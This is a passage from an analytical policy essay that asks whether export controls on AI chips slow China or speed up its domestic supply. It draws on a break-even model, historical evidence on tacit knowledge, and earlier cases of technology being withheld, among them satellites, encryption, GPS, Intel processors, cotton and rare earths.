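If export controls reduce a rival's compute now but make its supply grow faster later, the gain eventually overtakes the loss. This compares the rival's path under controls with the path it would have taken without them, whereas the previous section's lag formula compared a follower with the leader.

Let the rival's effective compute start at C and grow by a factor of g a year without controls, so that after t years it is C × g^t. A control divides the starting amount by k but raises yearly growth to g′. The controlled path is then (C/k) × g′^t. The two are equal when (g′/g)^t = k, which gives the break-even time:

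T = ln k / ln (g′/g)

With k = 4, g = 4 and g′ = 5, T is ln 4 / ln 1.25, or about 6.2 years. At first the rival is 12 months behind where it would have been without the control. After three years it is about six months behind, and after ten it is seven months ahead, so supporters and critics of the control can both be right if they judge it at different times. The control delays capabilities that need less than about 5,500 times the starting compute and brings forward those that need more.

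The table gives T in years when growth without controls is g = 4.

| Initial cut | g′ = 4.5 | g′ = 5 | g′ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 5.9 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| k = 4 | 11.8 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| k = 23.6 | 26.8 | 14.2 | 7.8 |

The last row uses a figure from *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), who found a 23.6-fold gap in performance between controlled and uncontrolled chips. They calculated that relaxing the rules would shrink the gap to 3.54-fold, which would give a T of 5.7 years at g′ = 5. Both figures are for single chips and probably overstate k, because a buyer can link more of the weaker chips together, smuggle the better ones or rent them abroad. Raising k may also raise g′, since a deeper cut presumably provokes a stronger response, so the table's rows and columns aren't independent.

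The break-even time, T, is much more sensitive to the growth that controls add than to anything else, so the dispute over China's earlier plans matters most in estimating that growth. Suppose Chinese compute grows fivefold a year under controls, and observers credit the controls with the whole rise from fourfold. T is then six years. If Beijing's existing programmes would have raised growth to 4.75-fold anyway, the controls added only the rise from 4.75 to 5, and T is 27 years.

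Chip factories also take years to build, so growth may not rise immediately. If it stays at g for the first three years, T is three years longer, or 9.2 years in the main example. If growth falls back once Chinese suppliers have copied what is easy to copy, the rival may never reach break-even.

The Cairo Review essay is more optimistic about China because its author doubted that the initial cut was large. In mid-2025 he wrote that both countries already had enough compute for at least the next two generations of models, and he expected the pressure on Chinese developers to ease as domestic supply grew. If k is only 1.25 and growth is 5 instead of 4, the break-even time is one year. He also noted that some supporters now admit the controls could take a decade to give American developers a clear advantage. In the main example, the controls would have been helping China for almost four years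 by then.

A general acceleration of AI favours supporters of the controls. If g and g′ rise in proportion, T doesn't change, but AI advances further before T is reached. Counting 6.2 years from October 2022 gives December 2028, and Anthropic expects the decisive systems that year. If Anthropic is right, the controls could delay China when it matters most, even if they later leave Huawei stronger than it would otherwise have been.

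Comparing American and Chinese chips can't by itself show whether export controls speed China up. Feith thinks Nvidia's advantage over Huawei could grow to 17 times by 2027, which seems to count against critics of the controls. But suppose Nvidia's chips improved sixfold over some period, while Huawei's improved fivefold with controls and would have improved only fourfold without them. Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia even though the controls had sped it up.

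## The case that know-how spreads through people

Supporters and critics of export controls argue mostly about chips. Those who stress know-how think a shortage of experienced people often holds latecomers back. A country can have the right equipment and all the published papers and still spend years failing at something an experienced visitor could fix in a week. The evidence comes from lasers, crystals, chemistry and nuclear weapons, and nearly all of it predates modern AI.

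### Skill that instructions leave out

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge and set it out at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). The usual example is riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride can't explain how they do it, and parents don't teach their children with a list of instructions. Polanyi argued that scientists rely on skills of this kind too.

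The sociologist Harry Collins turned the idea into something he could study in laboratories. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, counts as tacit anything scientists can pass on by personal contact but can't, or at least don't, set out in formulae, diagrams or words. He lists five kinds:

- Concealed knowledge: the expert keeps a trick back, or the journal has no room for it.
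- Mismatched salience: the expert doesn't realise that the newcomer needs to be told something, and the newcomer doesn't know to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge: the expert has to point, demonstrate or let the newcomer feel, because words and pictures won't do.
- Unrecognised knowledge: the expert does something important without noticing, and a visitor picks up the habit.
- Uncognised knowledge: people do it without knowing how, as when they speak their own language correctly.

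Better instructions don't remove the need for such skill. Ide (2026) notes in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that readers usually need tacit knowledge to interpret instructions and adapt them to real conditions. In his economic model, each expert can teach only a few newcomers at a time, so skill spreads much more slowly than a document does.

### Copying a laser

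The best-known evidence is a study of physicists trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. It cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

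Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve main links between laboratories involved someone moving for a long period. Two attempts to learn from people who had never built the laser failed, even though those people had all the details. Another British group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

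In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later gave an example of what people learned through contact. The circuit diagram showed a lead running from a large capacitor to the top electrode. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long for the laser to work, but someone who had visited another laboratory would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

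Contact could also show that a difficult step was unnecessary. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one British group found impossible. But another British group had made working electrodes by filing them roughly to shape, and an American group had made them from lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that cooperation between the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

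Some of the difficulty came from secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Competing laboratories let visitors in and answered their questions truthfully, but didn't volunteer anything.

Collins chose this case to illustrate his argument and admits it was probably unusually suitable because the technique was new and experimental. The laboratories that arranged visits may also have been keener or better funded. A British defence laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians, so strong groups may lose little time by working alone.

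His study of sapphire describes a longer delay. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals had a very high quality factor, a measure of how long an object rings after someone strikes it. Their highest figure was 400 million, but nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. The Russians had described their method in a book published in English in 1985. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, still without success. He returned in June 1999, and after another week they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

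The Glasgow team had learned to hang the crystal from a short, fine silk thread instead of piano wire, and to grease the thread by rubbing it behind an ear. They stopped spending hours on a near-perfect vacuum for every trial. Most importantly, they learned to keep making tiny adjustments for days after they would once have accepted a poor result. The visits also convinced them that the Russian figures were genuine, which made it worth continuing to try.

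Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to missing tacit knowledge. Western physicists had also doubted the Russian results. In July 1999 an Australian group reported that it had repeated them independently, so visits were a quick way to learn the method but not the only one.

### Rebuilding the atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to AI, because states competed to build them, guarded the details and spied on one another. In a 1995 study reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether a country could build a bomb simply by following a design.

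The first atomic bomb was much harder to build than expected from the physics. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of its design. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many of them worked on practical problems, such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles and setting it off at every point at almost the same moment.

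The table gives the dates for the first five countries to test a bomb, and what each had from an earlier successful programme.

| Country | Start and first test | Years | Documents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 | None | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 | A detailed description and diagram of the American bomb | None |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | 5 | A manual that former Los Alamos staff wrote largely from memory | Some of the 20 or more British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
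| France | 1955–1960 | 5 | No known design | None who had designed a bomb |
| China | About 1955–1964 | 9 | Shredded but legible Soviet notes | Two Soviet designers who told them very little |

Spies gave the Soviet Union a large number of documents. The physicist Yakov Terletsky recalled finding about 10,000 pages of reports, mostly American and classified, in the intelligence service's safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*. The most useful material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission to Los Alamos, who handed over a description and diagram of the American bomb. Soviet scientists decided to copy it because they knew that it worked. Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, said they still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number.

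The stolen papers, together with a history of the project that the US government published in 1945, mainly saved the Soviet team from exploring dead ends. The Americans had pursued several approaches at once because they didn't know which would succeed. The Soviet Union could concentrate on plutonium first and build up uranium separation more slowly.

Britain had people as well as documents, including Fuchs, whose memory of the work was outstanding. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode, because nobody in the British mission had worked on that. They also couldn't stop the explosive charges from shrinking unevenly in their moulds, and eventually filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 British planners expected all their atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 it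 had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build the bomb, despite its advantage in personal contact. Stalin gave the bomb enormous priority, while British officials sometimes refused to release skilled staff. Contact may still have helped Britain, but the comparison shows that money and political priority can outweigh it. The dates also include the time each country needed to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, which could take longer than designing the bomb.

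Two other cases make it a little easier to separate the difficulty of designing a bomb from that of getting its fuel. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. Its staff could read Los Alamos's documents and use American plutonium and uranium, but few of them had designed a bomb and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore's first three tests were failures or disappointments, partly because it had chosen to try new designs. Later, according to American officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested. Pakistan still needed several years to master the implosion system, which uses explosives to squeeze the bomb's core.

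MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said a new recruit with the right training in physics needed five years to become useful. One had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and found he couldn't. By one count, the United States never had more than about 80 fully experienced designers.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded that the skill of designing nuclear weapons could be lost. If countries stopped designing and testing them for about two generations, everyone who knew how would have retired or died, and their successors would have to reinvent much of it from the documents. A pause in American testing from 1958 to 1961 gave a hint of this. Some senior staff left, and the younger ones began to trust their computer programs too much. After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories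 had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. Later writers on disarmament have taken up the idea. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, for example, Ritchie (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

Designers had a reason to stress their own judgement, because many opposed a ban on testing. But neither colleagues who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied that tacit knowledge mattered. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a country starting again would have one great advantage over Los Alamos, because it would know that a bomb was possible. They also found that tacit knowledge seemed to matter less for moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, a step that three of the next four countries completed faster than the United States had.

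### When scientists move or lose touch

Case studies can show how contact helps, but not how much difference it makes across a whole field. Two groups of economists have tried to measure this effect using political events that moved or separated scientists.

After Hitler took power in 1933, German universities dismissed scientists who had at least one Jewish grandparent, and many of them went to the United States. *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) studies the chemists among them, because chemists patent much of what they invent, while research in physics was often classified (*Jews who fled Nazis revolutionized US science, Stanford economist says*, 2014). It compares American patents between 1920 and 1970 in the émigrés' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés'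 fields and stayed high into the 1950s (NBER, *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States*, 2014).

The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow in America anyway. To address this, Moser and her colleagues used the fields the dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, which couldn't have been chosen in response to American opportunities after their dismissal. This method also showed a substantial increase. They then traced the careers of more than 500,000 American inventors and found that the émigrés had mainly drawn new researchers into their fields rather than making existing inventors more productive. This fits the view that newcomers learn a skill by working beside someone who has it, but an eminent arrival could also attract people by making a subject fashionable.

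Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the opposite case. The First World War split the world's scientists into an Allied camp and a Central one led by Germany, and Allied scientists boycotted the other side after the war until 1926. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. The share of citations that went to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85 per cent. Citations to the other camp's pre-war work didn't fall in the same way, so scientists probably didn't know about the new research. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy, they would have dropped the older papers too.

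The study then compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. If a field's progress were proportional to its output, work that used to take seven years would take ten. The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who depended on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who depended on the top 3 per cent.

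This study can't separate the effect of losing personal contact from the effect of slower access to publications. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard's library before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The results do show that a break in contact can hurt the side that imposes it, since the American biochemists belonged to the camp that organised the boycott.

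### What this means for a latecomer

If skill travels with people, latecomers who have contact with experienced scientists should catch up faster, and those without it should stay behind for some time even after the documents leak. A rival company that hires a laboratory's scientists would then gain more than a spy who steals their notes.

The first few people should matter most. Suppose that each experienced researcher can bring two newcomers up to the same standard in a year, and that everyone stays. The number of skilled people then triples every year. A laboratory that starts with one has 81 after four years, while a laboratory that starts with nine reaches 81 in two. The eight extra people save two years, and another 18 would save only one more. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a government trying to keep know-how in the country gets much less than eight-ninths of the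 benefit if it stops eight out of nine people from leaving.

One person rarely knows every part of a large project, and even the British scientists from Los Alamos had gaps in their combined knowledge. A latecomer therefore needs people from several parts of the leading laboratory, or has to rediscover the missing knowledge itself.

Skilled engineers also help a latecomer only if it has chips, because they can't train a frontier model without them. This view therefore limits the case for export controls but doesn't contradict it. Controls could work well on chips while the people who know how to use them keep moving between countries.

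### How much of the skill software can carry

The main objection is that AI isn't much like a laser. A diagram of a laser leaves out most of what a builder needs, but a model's published weights are the finished product, so anyone who downloads them gets practically the same model the developer trained. The British group whose copied laser failed couldn't copy details it hadn't noticed, but copying a file captures every detail. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves say that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it.

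Collins also expects skills to become routine over time. Scientists learn to explain what they used to do without thinking, and companies package a difficult procedure so that the user needs little skill. This happened with the TEA laser, which one British laboratory bought from a Canadian company after failing to build its own. Similarly, a laboratory that can't build a model can download an open-weight one for free, and distillation can pass on some of a closed model's abilities without anyone meeting.

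But a laboratory can buy a laser without learning how to design a better one. Similarly, a country that has a model's weights can use or adapt that model, but the weights don't show how the developer chose the training data, which experiments failed, or what the staff did when a training run started to go wrong. The tacit knowledge view therefore explains who can build the next frontier model much better than it explains who can use AI.

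Published training code closes part of this gap. A computer runs only the steps in the code, so a programmer can't leave one out as easily as someone writing a laboratory report can. Much of what Collins calls concealed or unrecognised knowledge has to be in the code for the program to work. But the code doesn't show why the programmer chose one setting over another, and a developer who wants to train a larger model on different chips may have to choose the settings again.

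Nuclear designers also used software, and by the 1990s their programs ran to between 100,000 and a million lines, but they still relied on experienced colleagues to judge which results to believe. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. This evidence applies less well to AI, because nuclear designers could rarely test the explosions they simulated, whereas an AI developer can test the model itself thousands of times and learn by trial and error without a teacher. The largest training runs are an exception, because few companies can afford to repeat them.

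From the mid-1970s, Iraq acquired furnaces, high-speed cameras, computers and weapons-related programs from abroad, but it had no nuclear bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that its great weakness was a lack of skilled people, though it had also lost a reactor to an Israeli air raid in 1981. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a stronger counterexample. Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they did. They didn't have to build it, however, and building is where most of the later programmes had struggled. In AI, a design is closer to a working product, because the product is software.

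AI might also start to do the teaching. A model that can diagnose a failing experiment would give a latecomer some of what a visitor used to bring. According to Taber (2013), Collins came to think that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to a whole society and that people can draw on it but machines can't, though language models do learn from an enormous amount of what societies have written. According to Ide, skill spreads more slowly if AI does the work that beginners used to do for the best experts, because fewer beginners then learn from them. It spreads faster if AI instead lets each expert supervise more beginners.

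Research on how AI itself spreads hasn't yet settled whether know-how travels mainly through people. *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2024) treats direct exchange between companies as the fastest route, ahead of joint research and trade, but doesn't test this part of its framework. A proper test would compare laboratories with similar chips and access to the same published weights, papers and code. If those that hire people from a leading developer reach the next level of capability sooner, the published material leaves out some useful know-how.

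## What buyers did when earlier technologies were withheld

Unlike the physicists who lacked the skill to copy a laser, customers under an export control may have plenty of skill and still be unable to get a product. The United States had put foreign buyers in that position several times before the chip controls of 2022, and enough time has passed to see what they did. Their experience supports the view that controls slow rivals down if they went without for years, and supports the critics if they got a replacement sooner than they would have without the control. As with China's chip industry, though, the replacement may have been planned before the restriction began.

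### Satellites without American parts

In the 1990s American companies dominated the market for commercial communications satellites and launched some of them on Chinese rockets. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying one of these satellites failed. Two American manufacturers allegedly helped Chinese engineers work out why it and an earlier rocket had failed, and members of Congress feared that such advice would improve Chinese missiles. Congress therefore put commercial satellites back on the munitions list, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), from March 1999.

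China could no longer buy American satellites, or foreign ones with American parts. Other countries could buy them but had to wait. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* explains that a manufacturer needed approval even to discuss technical details with its customer or to get insurance, which usually came from London.

The French company Alcatel Space responded by marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly without American parts. The first one went up on a Chinese rocket in April 2005, six years after the rule changed. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, built another for the Indonesian operator Indosat to launch from China in 2009, according to Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008). In the same article, a manager at the supplier Com Dev said the company had bought a lot of American material before the change but had since reduced its dependence on it.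 China also developed its own satellite platform, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

Critics of the rule point to the decline in American sales. According to The Space Review, the American share of the market fell from 83 per cent before 1999 to 50 per cent afterwards, while Alcatel's share rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004. A 2007 US Air Force study, which used a different measure, found a fall from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05.

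Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, argues that the rule explains much less of the fall in the American share than people assume. The share was already recovering by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The fall also coincided with a collapse in the telecommunications industry, in which the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt and Teledesic cancelled a large constellation.

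The figures also have a timing problem, because the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually two or three years after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996–98 therefore came from orders placed before 1996, when satellites were also on the munitions list. Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite brought in no revenue until 2005, the last year of the period in which it supposedly reduced the American share.

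Individual orders are better evidence of the American export rules' effect than market shares. The Space Review found that Chinese operators had chosen no satellite subject to those rules since 1999 and had instead ordered more than six from Europe and Israel. It also reports that in 2003 the operator Arabsat left its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, for the European company Astrium, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. American companies therefore lost some sales to suppliers in allied countries because of the rules.

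Thales had dropped its ITAR-free satellites by 2013, and a State Department investigation found that the most profitable model had always contained American parts, because suppliers had neglected to get export licences. In 2011 the State and Defense departments had provisionally concluded that commercial satellites could leave the munitions list without threatening national security, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). The satellites left the list in 2014, but the ban on sales to China stayed.

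These figures measure who sold satellites, not how soon China learned to build good ones. Hoffner thinks researchers still need to find out how much the rules slowed China's space industry.

### Encryption

Encryption software was much easier to replace. For most of the 1990s, American companies could freely export ordinary encryption programs only if the programs used short keys, usually of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2^40) possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the exported version of Netscape's web browser by trying keys for eight days on about 120 computers. Netscape's American version used 128-bit keys, and trying all of those at the same speed would have taken about 3 × 10^26 times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

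Foreigners could get strong encryption with little delay despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program, PGP, appeared in the United States in 1991 and soon spread abroad over the internet. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a newer version from printed books, which were legal to export. In 1995, the year Netscape published its protocol for secure web connections, Eric Young and Tim Hudson in Australia wrote a free program that implemented it at full strength. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of the controls in January 2000.

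The controls may have won these foreign products some customers, but they weren't what made the products possible. Academics had been publishing the main methods since the 1970s, and a competent programmer anywhere could turn them into software.

The restrictions did affect most users abroad, who never looked for a replacement and kept the weak encryption that came with their browser. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, which attackers could exploit. A foreign intelligence service could get strong encryption immediately while ordinary users stayed exposed, much as Commey's model predicts for withheld AI models.

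### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) took much longer to replace. The United States made the signal free to everyone, but until May 2000 it reduced the accuracy for civilians to about 100 metres. The American military could also deny the signal to a region in wartime.

China approved its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994. It launched the first two satellites in 2000, offered a regional service from 2012 and covered the whole world in 2020. European governments approved theirs, Galileo, in 2002 and began offering services in December 2016. For civilian users, both systems are now about as accurate as GPS or better.

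It is hard to credit American restrictions with either Galileo or BeiDou. Europe approved Galileo two years after Washington stopped degrading the GPS signal, though European governments still worried that Washington might restrict it again. They also wanted the industry and the prestige. Chinese engineers proposed a navigation system in 1983, before GPS was complete. China approved BeiDou in 1994, two years before the Taiwan Strait crisis, when the United States is often said to have prompted the programme by cutting off GPS to Chinese missiles. Hoffner cites both systems as evidence that Europe and China were building up their space industries regardless of American export law.

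Europe's Galileo satellite navigation system shows that governments may pay for an alternative even when nobody is withholding the original. Lifting a restriction may therefore do little to stop a project begun as a precaution. Neither Galileo nor China's BeiDou shows how much harm a real cut-off would have done, because Europe and China kept using GPS while they built their own systems.

### Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers

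In 2013 Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, became the world's fastest supercomputer. It did most of its arithmetic on Xeon Phi chips from the American company Intel. Its builder, the National University of Defense Technology, planned to install the next generation of Xeon Phi and pass 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) in 2016, according to TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year*.

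In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence for such sales and then refused one, according to an Intel statement quoted by WikiChip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) made the restriction public the following February. It listed the university and three supercomputing centres because officials believed China was using the Tianhe machines in "nuclear explosive activities".

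Sixteen months later, China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which ran entirely on Chinese-designed processors. It reached 93 petaflops on Linpack, the standard speed test, nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, thought the ban probably hadn't affected TaihuLight's timing, because the builders already planned to use the new chip. They had used an earlier version in a supercomputer in 2011. Sixteen months would also be very little time to design a processor, make more than 40,000 of them and build a computer around them, so TaihuLight is weak evidence that the ban backfired.

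The ban did delay Tianhe-2's upgrade, by one to two years. TOP500's *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* says the university had to turn to "plan B", a Chinese chip called the Matrix-2000. The chip's peak speed was about 2.5 trillion operations a second, compared with 1 trillion for the old Xeon Phi and about 3 trillion for the one Intel couldn't sell. In September 2017 the upgrade was only a quarter complete, though its builders expected to finish by November, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017). The upgraded machine was slightly slower than planned and still used Intel's ordinary processors alongside the Chinese chips.

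Even the Matrix-2000 wasn't purely a response to the ban, because the university was already planning it, according to WikiChip. Feldman believed the embargo had led China to try harder to produce such chips, but he didn't say how much harder. China as a whole lost less time than the university did, since researchers with access to TaihuLight had a faster machine by June 2016.

TaihuLight was weaker than its ranking suggested. The ranking was based on Linpack, which mostly measures arithmetic, while many scientific programs spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory. On HPCG (2016), a test that depends more on memory, TaihuLight scored 0.37 petaflops, below the 0.58 of the older, Intel-based Tianhe-2. The next Sunway chip performed 4.5 times as many operations per second but had only 2.25 times the memory bandwidth, according to slides from SC21 (2021), a supercomputing conference.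 It could therefore move half as much data per operation as its predecessor.

The United States eventually targeted the replacements too, adding several Chinese chip designers and the centre that houses TaihuLight to the Entity List in April 2021 (Federal Register, 2021).

### Cotton during the American Civil War

In all four cases, it is hard to know what would have happened without the restriction. Economists have found two supply shocks that allow a better comparison, because some industries depended on the missing input much more than others.

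In 1860 Britain's cotton mills got 77 per cent of their cotton from the United States and 17 per cent from India. From 1861 a naval blockade in the American Civil War cut off much of the American supply, and at the worst point the mills' output fell by as much as half. Indian cotton was the only large alternative, but it was dirty, its fibres were short and its seeds were hard to remove.

In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention*, Hanlon (2015) used British patents to study how inventors responded. He compared patents for three types of machine that dealt with problems specific to Indian cotton with patents for 19 other types used to prepare and spin cotton. If the war had made everyone more inventive, patents for all 22 types should have risen together.

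The three types of machine that helped with Indian cotton rose from 4–6 per cent of the patents before the war to more than 15 per cent at the peak in 1863, then fell back to 6 per cent by 1867. In an earlier version of the paper, Hanlon estimated that patents for these machines roughly tripled relative to the others (a rise of 1.127 in logarithms, and e^1.127 ≈ 3.1). With only three affected types, this could have been chance, so he repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible groups of three. Hardly any of them showed an effect as large.

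The inventions also seem to have worked. Mills lost about 22 per cent of the weight of Indian cotton as waste in 1862, but between 15.5 and 17.9 per cent by 1866–68. This was still more than the roughly 10 per cent lost from other cotton. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton recovered to its pre-war level, even though Indian cotton had become much more plentiful. The prices of Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which inventors had largely ignored, didn't recover in the same way.

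This is good evidence that a shortage changes what people invent, because the war's causes had nothing to do with British textile machinery and the British government hardly intervened. The inventions helped British mills manage with worse cotton, but they didn't come close to making up for the lost supply while the war lasted. Production recovered almost as soon as the war ended. The mills returned to better cotton when they could, and by the late 1870s India's share of British cotton imports was back to its prewar level.

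### Rare earths after 2010

China caused the other shock by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in small amounts in magnets, batteries, catalysts and many electronic products. It mined 98 per cent of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 per cent, and prices rose 10-fold to 45-fold, depending on the metal. China dropped the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

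Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, calculated each manufacturing industry's exposure by multiplying the amount of each metal it needed by a measure of how hard that metal was to replace, then adding up the results. They then compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010, using patents for ways to use rare earths more efficiently or do without them.

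Outside China, an industry whose exposure was one standard deviation higher produced 7.4 per cent more of these patents after the restrictions. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, which would leave them about 3 per cent higher after eight years. That gain is small, but it is surprising for industries that had lost a cheap input.

Demand for electric cars and wind turbines, which both use rare-earth magnets, was growing at the same time. Alfaro and colleagues also compared each industry with the same industry in China, which faced the same boom but had plenty of rare earths. The exposed industries outside China still did better than their Chinese counterparts. The rush of patents also faded after China lifted the quotas, which a lasting boom in green technology wouldn't explain. The estimate for China alone is too imprecise to show whether innovation there rose or fell.

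After China first restricted rare earths, manufacturers learned to use less of the metals much faster than anyone found new supplies. A plant in Malaysia began producing in 2013, but new sources took years to reach the market and ran below capacity. Fifteen years after the restrictions began, China could still use controls on rare earths to put pressure on every country, according to the American think tank IFP (2025).

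In the economic model that Alfaro and colleagues built to match their data, the rare earth restrictions left other countries slightly poorer, even after new technology made up for almost all of their loss. Rare earths are a very small part of most products, so a manufacturer could often pay ten times as much for them and stay in business. Compute is one of the largest costs of developing AI, so a similar price rise would do far more damage to developers.

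Both studies fit Acemoglu's theory. Inventors worked on ways to use Indian cotton because it was a fairly good substitute for American cotton. Rare earths have few good substitutes, so inventors looked for ways to use less of them.

### What made substitution fast

The table counts years from the restriction, except for satellite navigation, where it counts from the approval of the new system.

| Technology | Ease of copying | Years to a substitute | Did it match the original? |
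|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial satellites | Hard, but Europe already made them | 6 | Mostly, but the most profitable model contained American parts |
| Encryption | Very easy | Less than 1 | Yes |
| Satellite navigation | Hard | 14 (Galileo), 26 (BeiDou) | Yes, in the end |
| Intel's Xeon Phi | Hard, but China was already planning a chip | About 3 | Nearly |
| American cotton | Britain couldn't grow it, but India could | 1–3 | No, it produced more waste |
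| Rare earths | Hard to mine and process | 3 or more for some new supply | No, China still dominates |

How quickly buyers replaced a withheld technology seems to depend more on how far along an alternative was when the restriction began than on how strongly they resented it. Ease of copying explains only the encryption case in the table. Satellites and processors are very hard to make, but buyers replaced them within several years because someone else was already making or designing an alternative. BeiDou and Galileo took much longer because their builders had to create a whole system.

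Buyers also replaced withheld goods faster when they could accept a slightly worse substitute, and when the restriction didn't cover the means of making it. Rare earths are the clearest example of a production bottleneck. Manufacturers redesigned products within a few years, but they couldn't open mines and processing plants nearly as fast.

These cases aren't a fair sample of all export controls, because people are more likely to remember bans that seemed to create a rival than bans after which little happened. Some Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc may belong in the second group. The table therefore probably makes substitution look more common than it is.

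AI chips resemble the Intel case in that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had designs when the controls began. But in 2015 Washington refused finished processors to a few named institutions, and other Chinese companies could still use foreign chip factories. The controls since 2022 also cover chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, so producing enough chips may take much longer than designing one. Even without controls, catching up with Nvidia is hard. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that its American competitors AMD and Intel had narrowed the gap, but not enough to threaten its dominance. The precedents suggest that China would have usable substitutes within a few years but would need much longer to match Nvidia in both quality and quantity.

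AI models are harder to classify because developers publish the weights of some and keep others closed. Once the weights are published, a model spreads as easily as encryption software did. Outsiders can't rebuild a closed model from published methods in a few months, the way programmers rebuilt Netscape's protocol, so how quickly buyers can replace it depends on how close the next developer is. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that, by one measure, the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

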